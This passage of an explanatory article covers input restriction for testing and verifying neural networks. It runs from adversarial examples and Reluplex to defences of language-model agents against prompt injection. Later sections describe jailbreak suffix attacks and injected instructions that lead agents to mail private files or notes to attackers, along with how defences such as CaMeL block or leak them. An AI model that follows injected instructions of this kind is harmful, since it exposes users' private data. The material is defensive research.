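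If the system also rejects the other 990,000 inputs, the attacker can no longer use half the failures, but both he and the developer can find the rest 50 times faster by random sampling. The developer has an advantage because he can test all 10,000 remaining inputs and correct the failures before release.

Keeping mostly safe inputs has the opposite effect. Only two failures are left, but both sides need a longer random search to find one. Tests that find no failures still put a tighter limit on the number of failures than they did before. After 10,000 such tests, the $3/n$ bound allows up to 300 failures in a set of a million inputs, but only 30 in a set of 100,000.

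### Covering a continuous space

Sensor readings and brightness levels have too many possible values to test them all, but a tester can still rule out failures if he knows how fast the output can change. Suppose a network computes a safety score that must stay above zero, and changing every input number by at most $r$ changes the score by at most $Kr$. Suppose also that each number runs from 0 to 1, and the tester tries every combination of ten values for each (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95). Every possible input is then within 0.05 of a tested input in each number. If the score is above $0.05K$ for all the tested inputs, it stays above zero for every possible input.

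With $d$ dimensions, this grid has $10^d$ points, which is 100 for two dimensions, 100,000 for five, and $10^{784}$ for an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Going from five dimensions to two removes 99.9% of the points, and the remaining 100 can be tested in seconds. Going from 784 to 700 removes an even larger share, but the remaining $10^{700}$ points are still impossible to test. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions, by 32 in five, and by about $10^{236}$ for the digit.

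Narrowing the range of each number can eliminate even more tests than removing dimensions. If every number can vary over only a tenth of its former range, one value replaces ten, and a single test at the centre covers the whole space, however many dimensions it has, provided the score there exceeds $0.05K$. However, $K$ tends to grow with the number of dimensions. For a weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights of average size 0.1, $K$ is 78.4, so the score has to exceed 3.92. If the score is only 1, the tester needs four values per pixel even in the narrowed range, or about $10^{472}$ tests.

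A simple formula gives the worst case of a weighted sum, as in the earlier linear example, so the tester doesn't need a grid. For a deep network, the tester usually knows only a conservative upper bound on $K$, which makes the grid finer than necessary.

### Gradients and queries

PGD doesn't need a grid because one backward pass gives the slope in every dimension. Extra dimensions add arithmetic to each pass without multiplying the number of passes. A 20-step search on a digit takes 20 gradients instead of $10^{784}$ tests, but unlike the grid, it can't prove that no failure exists.

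The advantage of gradients over random changes grows with the input's dimension, $d$. In the earlier illustration with 784 pixels, a change that follows the gradient moves the weighted sum by 7.84. A random change of the same size per pixel typically moves it by only $0.01\times\sqrt{784}$, or 0.28. The gradient is $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective, which is 28 times here and would be 56 times for an image with four times as many pixels.

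Someone without the network's parameters can estimate the gradient by querying the network once with the original input, then once more for each of the $d$ input numbers, with only that number changed slightly. This takes $d+1$ queries, which is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A 20-step search on the CIFAR-10 image would take over 61,000 queries. Averaging the slopes in a few random directions takes fewer queries, but the estimate becomes noisier as $d$ grows.

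If the allowed set had ten adjustable numbers, each step would need just 11 queries. The developer can already compute the whole gradient in one pass, so having fewer dimensions saves the most work for a searcher without the parameters, who is more likely to be an outside attacker than the defender.

There is some evidence that a smaller range helps gradient searches too. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that the number of steps PGD needs to get close to a local maximum grows polynomially, not exponentially. They also found that PGD converges faster when both the inputs and the permitted change are on a smaller scale. The proof covers an untrained two-layer network with random weights, and it requires a small enough limit on the change. The hidden layer must have at least about $d^{5/2}$ units, where $d$ is the number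 of input values. For an MNIST digit that is roughly 17 million units, ignoring a constant factor, so the theorem only partly explains the speed of real attacks.

### Does a larger input make a network more vulnerable?

The formula from Goodfellow and colleagues predicts that the damage from a small change grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this prediction. Developers normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, because otherwise the signal would grow from layer to layer. A typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the shift is

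$$\epsilon\times d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

With a change of 0.1 per pixel, this gives 2.8 for a 28-by-28-pixel digit and 5.6 for a 56-by-56-pixel digit, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the damage.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in a wide class of deep networks, including convolutional ones. The proof assumes that the weights are random with an average of zero, are independent between layers, and have a spread set by the number of inputs to each unit. It also assumes that each unit passes on a signal half of the time and that every pixel connects to the output in a similar way. Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, and the theorems don't cover residual connections, which many modern networks use to carry signals past a layer. The argument also treats the loss as linear near each image.

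To test whether the growth continued after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with $\sqrt d$, and the larger images were easier to attack. PGD training weakened this effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on unattacked images had started to fall. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fortieth of the standard 8/255 limit, so the experiment tested only the case in which the straight-line approximation works best.

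Other researchers locate the problem in the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where almost every point is close to the boundary of any region that covers half of the surface. Suppose there are two classes, each spread evenly over half of a sphere of radius 1. For at least one class, whatever the classifier, the share of points that it gets wrong or that have an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$ is at least

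$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. At a distance of 0.1, this guarantees such failures for 99% of the points in 1,000 dimensions and 24% in 100. In ten dimensions, it guarantees nothing.

Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, so real images are not spread evenly across the space of possible images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should make classification easier, so they blame the classifiers for adversarial examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that people seem to classify images robustly, which is another objection to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable.

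Shafahi and colleagues concluded that dimension isn't the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier is equally robust at every size if the permitted change grows in proportion to the image. Ordinary networks were still easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They then compared 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, to CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, apparently because photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits.

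These results make shrinking the images less appealing. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that measuring data in fewer dimensions could improve robustness if accuracy doesn't suffer. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried this on about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, PGD training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the reduced ones. Shrinking real photographs loses information, unlike shrinking images that were enlarged by copying pixels.

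A developer might instead keep the whole image but limit which parts an attacker can change. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random selection of the 150,528 numbers in each photograph. When they limited how much each number could change, the attack's success depended almost entirely on that limit multiplied by the share of numbers it could change. An attacker restricted to half of the numbers could compensate by changing each twice as much. The success rate dropped substantially only when the share fell below about 10%. Godfrey and colleagues note that an attacker can probably do better with particular sets of numbers, so random selections may understate the danger.

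### Testing combinations of settings

Some inputs consist of separate settings, and a failure may depend on only a few of them. A program might crash whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, whatever its other settings are. A tester then needs only a set of tests in which each small combination of settings appears at least once, rather than every complete input.

Three on/off switches allow eight possible tests, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all four settings of every pair of switches. Such a list is called a covering array, which IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines as a table in which any $t$ columns contain every possible combination of $t$ values at least once. Finding the smallest covering array is hard, so practical tools generate one that is nearly as small.

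The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a system with 34 on/off switches. It has $2^{34}$ possible inputs, about 17 billion, and testing them all would take 54 years at ten tests per second. If no failure involves more than three switches, 33 tests are enough, and 85 are enough for failures involving up to four.

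A small number of tests can be enough because each one covers thousands of combinations. There are 5,984 ways to choose three of the 34 switches, and each trio has eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 combinations to cover. Each test covers 5,984 of them, one for each trio. For a system with ten switches, SBA Research (2019) gives a set of 13 tests that covers all 960 three-way combinations.

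A random test includes a given three-way combination with probability 1/8, so $n$ random tests miss it with probability $(7/8)^n$. With 34 switches, the expected number of missed combinations is $47{,}872\times(7/8)^n$, which falls below one at 81 tests. Some list of 81 tests must therefore include every combination, and a carefully constructed list needs only 33. With 68 switches, the same estimate is 97 tests, so doubling the number of switches adds only 16 tests to the estimate, even though it squares the number of possible inputs.

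The method depends on failures involving few settings, and there is good evidence that they do in conventional software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that 67% of the failures in a NASA application were triggered by a single value, 93% by at most two values, and 98% by at most three. In the other applications they studied, no failure needed more than six. Testing only pairs of values can still miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, say that combinatorial testing can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

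Neural networks often violate the assumption that a failure depends on only a few settings. An adversarial change to a photograph may need thousands of pixel values to shift slightly in the right directions, and no three of those shifts cause the failure on their own. If a failure needed one exact setting of all 34 switches, 33 tests would have about a one in 500 million chance of finding it. Covering arrays are more promising for the options around a model, such as which tools an agent can use and what language the user writes in. Even then, each combination leaves a huge number of possible texts to test.

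### Training on short attacks and testing on long ones

A defender may be able to search a small set without restricting the attacker, if training on that set also protects against inputs outside it. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied this with adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They claim that to resist suffixes of length $M$, a model needs training only on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$.

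The proof uses a much simpler model, a transformer with a single layer and no non-linear attention. It receives examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the next value, while the attacker alters extra examples at the end. For this model, the part of the bound on the error that depends on the two lengths is proportional to

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4.$$

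If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender can keep this part of the bound constant by doubling the length used in training. The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original examples and that the attacker can change each extra example only by a limited amount. Because it is an upper bound with unknown constants, we can't use it to work out how long the training suffixes for a real model should be.

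Fu and colleagues therefore trained five open language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens found with GCG, a token search guided by gradients. They then attacked the models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting. When the test also used GCG, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the suffix length in tokens, at above 0.7 in all five models.

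The time saved was modest compared with the difference in the size of the sets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{141}$ times as many suffixes of 50 tokens as of 20. Training Vicuna-7B, one of the models, took 13.8 hours with the shorter suffixes and 20.4 hours with the longer ones. GCG tries only a tiny share of the possible suffixes, so its running time depends mainly on the number of steps and the length of the text it processes.

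Protection against other attacks was uneven. On two kinds of suffix attack that the models hadn't trained on, the relationship with length appeared in only some of the models. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the whole request, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes, so training on longer suffixes didn't give better protection against PAIR. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene, fell from 76% to zero after training on 20-token suffixes. Each figure comes from only 100 requests. The trained models gave less useful answers to ordinary questions than before, though roughly as good as those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

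### Why exact checking is hard

A grid is too large and a gradient search can miss failures, so a tester may want to prove that a network has none. This problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. A fast method for one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them.

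One way to see the difficulty is to build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of true/false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to satisfy every condition at once. This task is NP-complete. Let the network's inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can score the example condition:

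$$1-\max(0,\;B-A-C)$$

The score is 0 when B is true and A and C are false, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 1 otherwise. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also subtracts $x-\max(0,2x-1)$ for each input $x$. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

The network adds the scores for all the conditions and subtracts the penalties. With $m$ conditions, its output reaches $m$ only if the inputs solve the puzzle. If an output of $m$ counts as a failure, checking whether the network can fail is the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast, exact way to check any network for failures would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

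Checking a claimed failure is much easier than finding one. Once someone specifies which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a failing input with that pattern or show that none exists. The search is difficult because a network with 200 units could have up to $2^{200}$ patterns, about $10^{60}$.

A smaller allowed set can reduce the number of on/off patterns to check by keeping some units always on or always off. If $x$ never exceeds 0.5, for example, the unit $\max(0,2x-1)$ is always off, and the tester can leave it out. If a restriction fixes 180 of a network's 200 units this way, at most $2^{20}$ patterns remain, about a million, and a computer can check each one.

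A narrow range of inputs doesn't guarantee a faster search. A network could multiply its inputs by 100 in the first layer and encode the same puzzle in numbers between 0 and 0.01, so a tester has to work out how many units remain undecided for each particular network and set of inputs. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so many trained networks may be easier to check than the puzzle network, especially small ones.

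## Restricting what a deployed model can receive

Exact checking is practical only when a network is small and few of its units are undecided. Most deployed models are far too large for it, but their developers have some control over what the models receive. Developers can describe each situation with a few numbers, round the inputs so that many different ones become identical, or pass on a stranger's text only as short answers in a fixed format. Each restriction leaves fewer inputs to search but discards information the model might have needed.

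### Aircraft encounters described by five numbers

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions by advising them when to turn. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers found that a set of neural networks could do the same job in less than 3 megabytes.

The system describes each encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, using seven values: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. The engineers allowed only a few fixed values for the last two and trained a separate network for each combination. This gave 45 networks with five inputs each. Each network scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

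Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations alone can't rule out a failure somewhere between the tested points, because the inputs are continuous. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can. Each network has 300 ReLU units and so up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, about $10^{90}$, but the program avoids trying most of them:

1. It writes the network and the failure it is looking for as linear equations and inequalities, with the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables.
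2. It finds values that satisfy the linear part, even if some units' outputs don't match their inputs.
3. It corrects the mismatched units one at a time, and repairs any other conditions that this breaks.
4. If it has corrected the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Throughout, it narrows the range that each variable can take, which settles some units without a split.

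Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. The program stops when it has found a failing input or ruled out every case. The table shows some of the properties that the researchers checked:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
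| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Both proved for all 42 | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | No answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failure found | 11 hours |

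The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers later decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

The researchers also used the same program to measure how much a smaller allowed set helps. For one encounter, they checked whether any small change to the five inputs could alter the advice. With a limit of 0.1 on each input, the program took about four hours to prove that no change could. With a limit of 0.01, it took six seconds. Making the allowed set 100,000 times smaller had made the proof about 2,400 times faster. When they tried to prove a similar property for all possible inputs at once, they succeeded only on small networks.

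These proofs aren't quite mathematical certainties, because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The program monitors the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error grows too large, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks and treats the ACAS Xu results as a sign that it could work on other real systems. Those systems would usually have many more inputs and units.

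ACAS Xu lost little by using so few inputs, since the lookup table had used the same seven values. However, the proofs cover only what those values can express. The values describe only one intruder, so the proofs don't cover an encounter with two. If a sensor reports a distance of two kilometres when the true distance is one, the network may give the advice that was proved correct for two kilometres, and the aircraft may still collide.

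### Driving tests with a few parameters

A self-driving car needs far more than five numbers to drive, so its developers can't restrict its inputs this severely, but they can restrict the tests. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of driving without a death. Scenario-based testing replaces most of this driving with simulations of particular dangerous situations.

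Suppose another car cuts in front of the car being tested. A developer might describe the scenario with three parameters: the gap between the cars, the difference in their speeds, and how hard the other driver brakes. With 20 values for each, there are 8,000 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. With ten parameters there would be about $10^{13}$, too many to simulate, so a program has to search for the dangerous ones, for example by starting from near misses and adjusting the parameters to make them worse.

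The 2020 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes a search of this kind over the behaviour of pedestrians and other vehicles. Researchers added the scenarios the search found to the training data of a driving system that learned by imitation, and the system became safer. This is adversarial training with an allowed set much smaller than the set of all possible camera images.

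A learning program can also control the surrounding traffic and receive a reward for causing crashes. The program learns little from most moments on the road because they are uneventful. Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning, which trains mainly on the moments that matter for safety. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the technique to generate adaptive tests. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites such work as evidence that learned searches can expose failures in automated vehicles.

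A search that favours dangerous scenarios exaggerates how often the car crashes, but the developer can correct for this. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ on real roads and $s(x)$ its probability in the tests. If $c(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate after $n$ tests is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,c(x_i).$$

Suppose 10,000 tests produce 50 crashes, all in scenarios that are 1,000 times more common in the tests than on the road. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, and the estimated rate is one crash per 200,000 encounters. Random sampling would need about 10 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

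The estimate is reliable only if $q$ is accurate and the tests include every kind of scenario that can cause a crash. Tests that vary only gaps and braking will never reveal that the car fails to recognise a ladder lying in the road. The car can still encounter one, because the developer has restricted only the tests.

### Fewer colours per pixel

Photographs contain more detail than people need to recognise what is in them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed removing some of it before the classifier sees the image. The usual 256 levels for each colour value take eight bits. To reduce a value $v$ between 0 and 1 to $b$ bits, the program computes

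$$v'=\frac{\operatorname{round}\big(v\,(2^b-1)\big)}{2^b-1}.$$

With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. A pixel at 0.1 becomes 0, even if an attacker first raises it to 0.4. This suits handwritten digits, which are mostly black and white already. With four bits there are 16 levels, and photographs still look almost normal.

The researchers tested this rounding against 9 to 11 attacks on each collection of images. The attackers knew the classifier's parameters but not that the system would round the image. In the table, the figures for attacked images are averages over all the attacks:

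| Images | Bits per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 (original) | 99.4% | 13.0% |
| MNIST | 1 | 99.3% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 (original) | 94.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 8 (original) | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 68.0% | 52.1% |

Rounding takes almost no computation, needs no retraining, and worked well alongside adversarial training. On MNIST, the researchers took a network trained against PGD with a limit of 0.3 and attacked it with a limit of 0.4. It got 14.8% of the images right on its own and 94.2% with one-bit rounding. An ordinary network with the same rounding got 87.6%.

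However, an attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit it. An image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture. The researchers therefore proposed using rounding as part of a detector, which runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, some rounded and some blurred, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the best versions caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

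In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) then designed attacks specifically for this defence. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. They therefore followed the gradient of the network without rounding. After each update to the image, they checked whether its rounded version also fooled the classifier, and they repeated the search from several random starting points.

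The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit tested with one-bit rounding and every CIFAR-10 photograph tested with three-bit rounding, but it needed larger changes. The average change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of 0.95 would shift each value by only about four colour levels, which is hard to see. The full detector also failed on every image, with average changes of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

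Feature squeezing made each attack somewhat harder but left at least one failure near every image tested. It also left far too many images for a developer to check, since reducing each pixel of an MNIST digit from 256 levels to two only cuts the number of possible versions from about $10^{1888}$ to about $10^{236}$.

### One code for many misspellings

Rounding is much more useful if it leaves so few inputs that a program can test them all. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) achieved this for misspelled text. The attacker can make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but can't alter the first or last letter. Under these rules, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. The film reviews in one test set average about $10^{97}$ variants each.

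The defence replaces every word with a code before the text reaches the classifier. If all the misspellings of a word have the same code, the classifier receives identical input for all of them and gives the same answer. But different words can share a misspelling. Both "at" and "aunt" can become "aut", for example, so a program given "aut" can't determine which word the writer meant.

One solution is to give the same code to any two words that share a misspelling. But this creates long chains, in which "at" ends up with the same code as "about" even though they have no misspelling in common. The classifier then can't tell many common words apart. Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two goals. They measured stability as

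$$\text{Stab}=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|$$

where $\rho(w_i)$ is how often word $w_i$ occurs, as a share of all words, and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes that the word and its misspellings can produce. The highest possible value is −1, when each word produces only one code. The other goal, fidelity, falls when words share a code, and falls most when several common words do. The program starts with a separate code for each of the 100,000 most common words. It then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity, and stops when no merger would help.

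A misspelling shared by several words gets the code of the most common one. The number of versions of a sentence that the classifier can receive is then the product of the number of codes each word can produce. If seven words in a ten-word sentence can produce only one code each and the other three can produce two each, there are $2^3=8$ versions. A program can run the classifier on all eight and find out for certain whether any permitted set of typos changes the answer.

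In practice, most test sentences had fewer than nine versions, and two thirds of the film reviews had just one. Only 0.009% of test examples had more than 10,000, and the researchers counted those as failures without checking them. The classifier itself was BERT, a language model from Google, and it needed only ordinary training on the encoded text. The results are averages over six language tasks:

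| System | Accuracy on correct spelling | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with codes that never separate words sharing a misspelling | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The attack figures for the first three systems come from a limited search, so their true robust accuracy is probably lower. The figures for the two encoded systems are exact, apart from the few examples counted as failures, so a better choice of typos could not reduce them.

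This guarantee lowered accuracy on correctly spelled text by ten percentage points. Many of the extra errors presumably come from sentences whose meaning depends on words that now share a code. The guarantee also covers only the typos the researchers allowed, so it does not apply if an attacker changes a first letter or adds a whole sentence. Jones and colleagues built a second set of codes for attackers who scramble all the inner letters of a word, and reached a robust accuracy of 81.4%. They think synonyms would be fairly easy to cover too, but added sentences and rearranged grammar would be much harder.

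Jones and colleagues note that earlier researchers took a similar approach to images, grouping pixel values so that they could compute exact robust accuracy on MNIST, but the method worked poorly on CIFAR-10. Misspellings are easier to group than shades of colour, because most strings of letters are not words and a program can assign them to a nearby word without losing much.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

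An agent that reads web pages and emails can't replace them with a few codes without losing most of their content, but the model that chooses the agent's actions may not need to read them. In *dual LLM* designs, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model uses the tools without receiving that text. An attacker can take over the quarantined model but can affect the agent's actions only through what that model is allowed to pass on.

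If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, the privileged model can receive just two messages. If it chooses from a list of 20 options, there are 20. If it may write 200 words freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are

$$10{,}000^{200}=10^{800}.$$

The attacker can still write any web page, but with a yes-or-no channel the privileged model receives only a yes or a no from it. A developer can run the model on both answers, several times each if its behaviour is partly random, and see whether either leads to harm without having to guess what the attacker might write.

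Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six ways to build agents on this principle. They doubt that agents meant to do anything at all can be made reliably safe with current language models, so each pattern deliberately limits what the agent can do. The patterns also differ in what they leave to an attacker:

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
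|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Request any of the listed actions, if he is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Cause a wrong answer about his own document |
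| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted results only as named variables | Change the contents of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the model chose before the deletion |

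In one example of map-reduce, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might open a malicious file and follow its instruction to send other files to the attacker. In the safer design, a quarantined model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get the malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

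### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a dual LLM design with rules about where data may go. It protects against attacks that leave the agent's plan unchanged but alter the data in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with his own. The agent will then follow its original plan and send him the report, even though he gave it no instructions.

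*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL handles such a request:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the address, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
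4. The interpreter attaches tags to each variable that record where the data came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy reads the tags and allows or blocks the call.

In the example, a policy could block the agent from emailing a private report to an address taken from a document that strangers can edit. The agent then couldn't send the report without the user's approval, even if the address was genuine.

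*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on users' tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than simpler defences, such as disabling tools that a task doesn't need or repeating the user's request after the untrusted data.

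This security depends on tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, uses the quarantined model to draft a reply, and sends it. Without tags, an instruction in the email can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply. The privileged model then sends the notes to the attacker, even though it never reads the instruction. With tags, anything the quarantined model writes after reading private data counts as private, and the interpreter blocks it from being sent.

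Information can still leak through the agent's choices. For example, a plan might send the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model answers yes to a question about the private notes, and a 0 otherwise. Neither number is tagged as private, so either can be sent, but the attacker learns the answer from which one arrives. To prevent this leak, CaMeL has a strict mode designed to also tag whatever depends on such a choice.

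Other tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) discusses agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step may depend on what appeared after the last click. Letting the privileged model look at the screen would break the separation. Even with a fixed plan, an attacker can do some damage by changing the values the plan uses to choose between branches. The researchers therefore limited how the plan could call the quarantined model and added redundant checks inside that model.

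### Restricting the type of data

In a strict dual LLM design, the privileged model can pass untrusted results around but can't read them. The design therefore doesn't work for a task such as fixing a bug that a stranger has reported, because the privileged model needs to know what the bug is. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents in which the quarantined model can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list written in advance.

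The first buys products from an online shop, and its attacker writes product reviews. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score. A median of whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take 21 values, counting halves, so for a given number of reviews there are at most 441 possible messages. A single malicious review can move the median only a little when there are many honest ones. The privileged model still reads the seller's product description as free text, so the design protects users from malicious reviewers but not from a dishonest seller.

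The second arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns each reply into a list of one-hour slots, and the privileged model compares them with the user's calendar. The week has 63 slots, so there are 39,711 ways for a reply to suggest three of them. The description of the meeting goes into the calendar as a variable that the privileged model can't read.

The third fixes software bugs. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores one copy of the code, and returns the type of bug, the expected difficulty and a list of suspicious places in the code. A planning model receives only this information and a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the bug report then chooses one plan, but may return only its number. The privileged model carries out the chosen plan on a clean copy of the code.

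The researchers compared each agent with an ordinary one that read everything:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 requests) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (100 pairs of people) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (180 bugs) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

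The first two agents showed no measurable loss in performance, because a few scores or time slots contain almost everything they need. The bug-fixing agent repaired 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer. Bug reports often explain in ordinary language what the software should do, and the permitted fields can't express that. Jacob and colleagues point out that the agent's 45% success rate with the defence is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, achieved without any defence. They expect stronger models to recover more of the loss.

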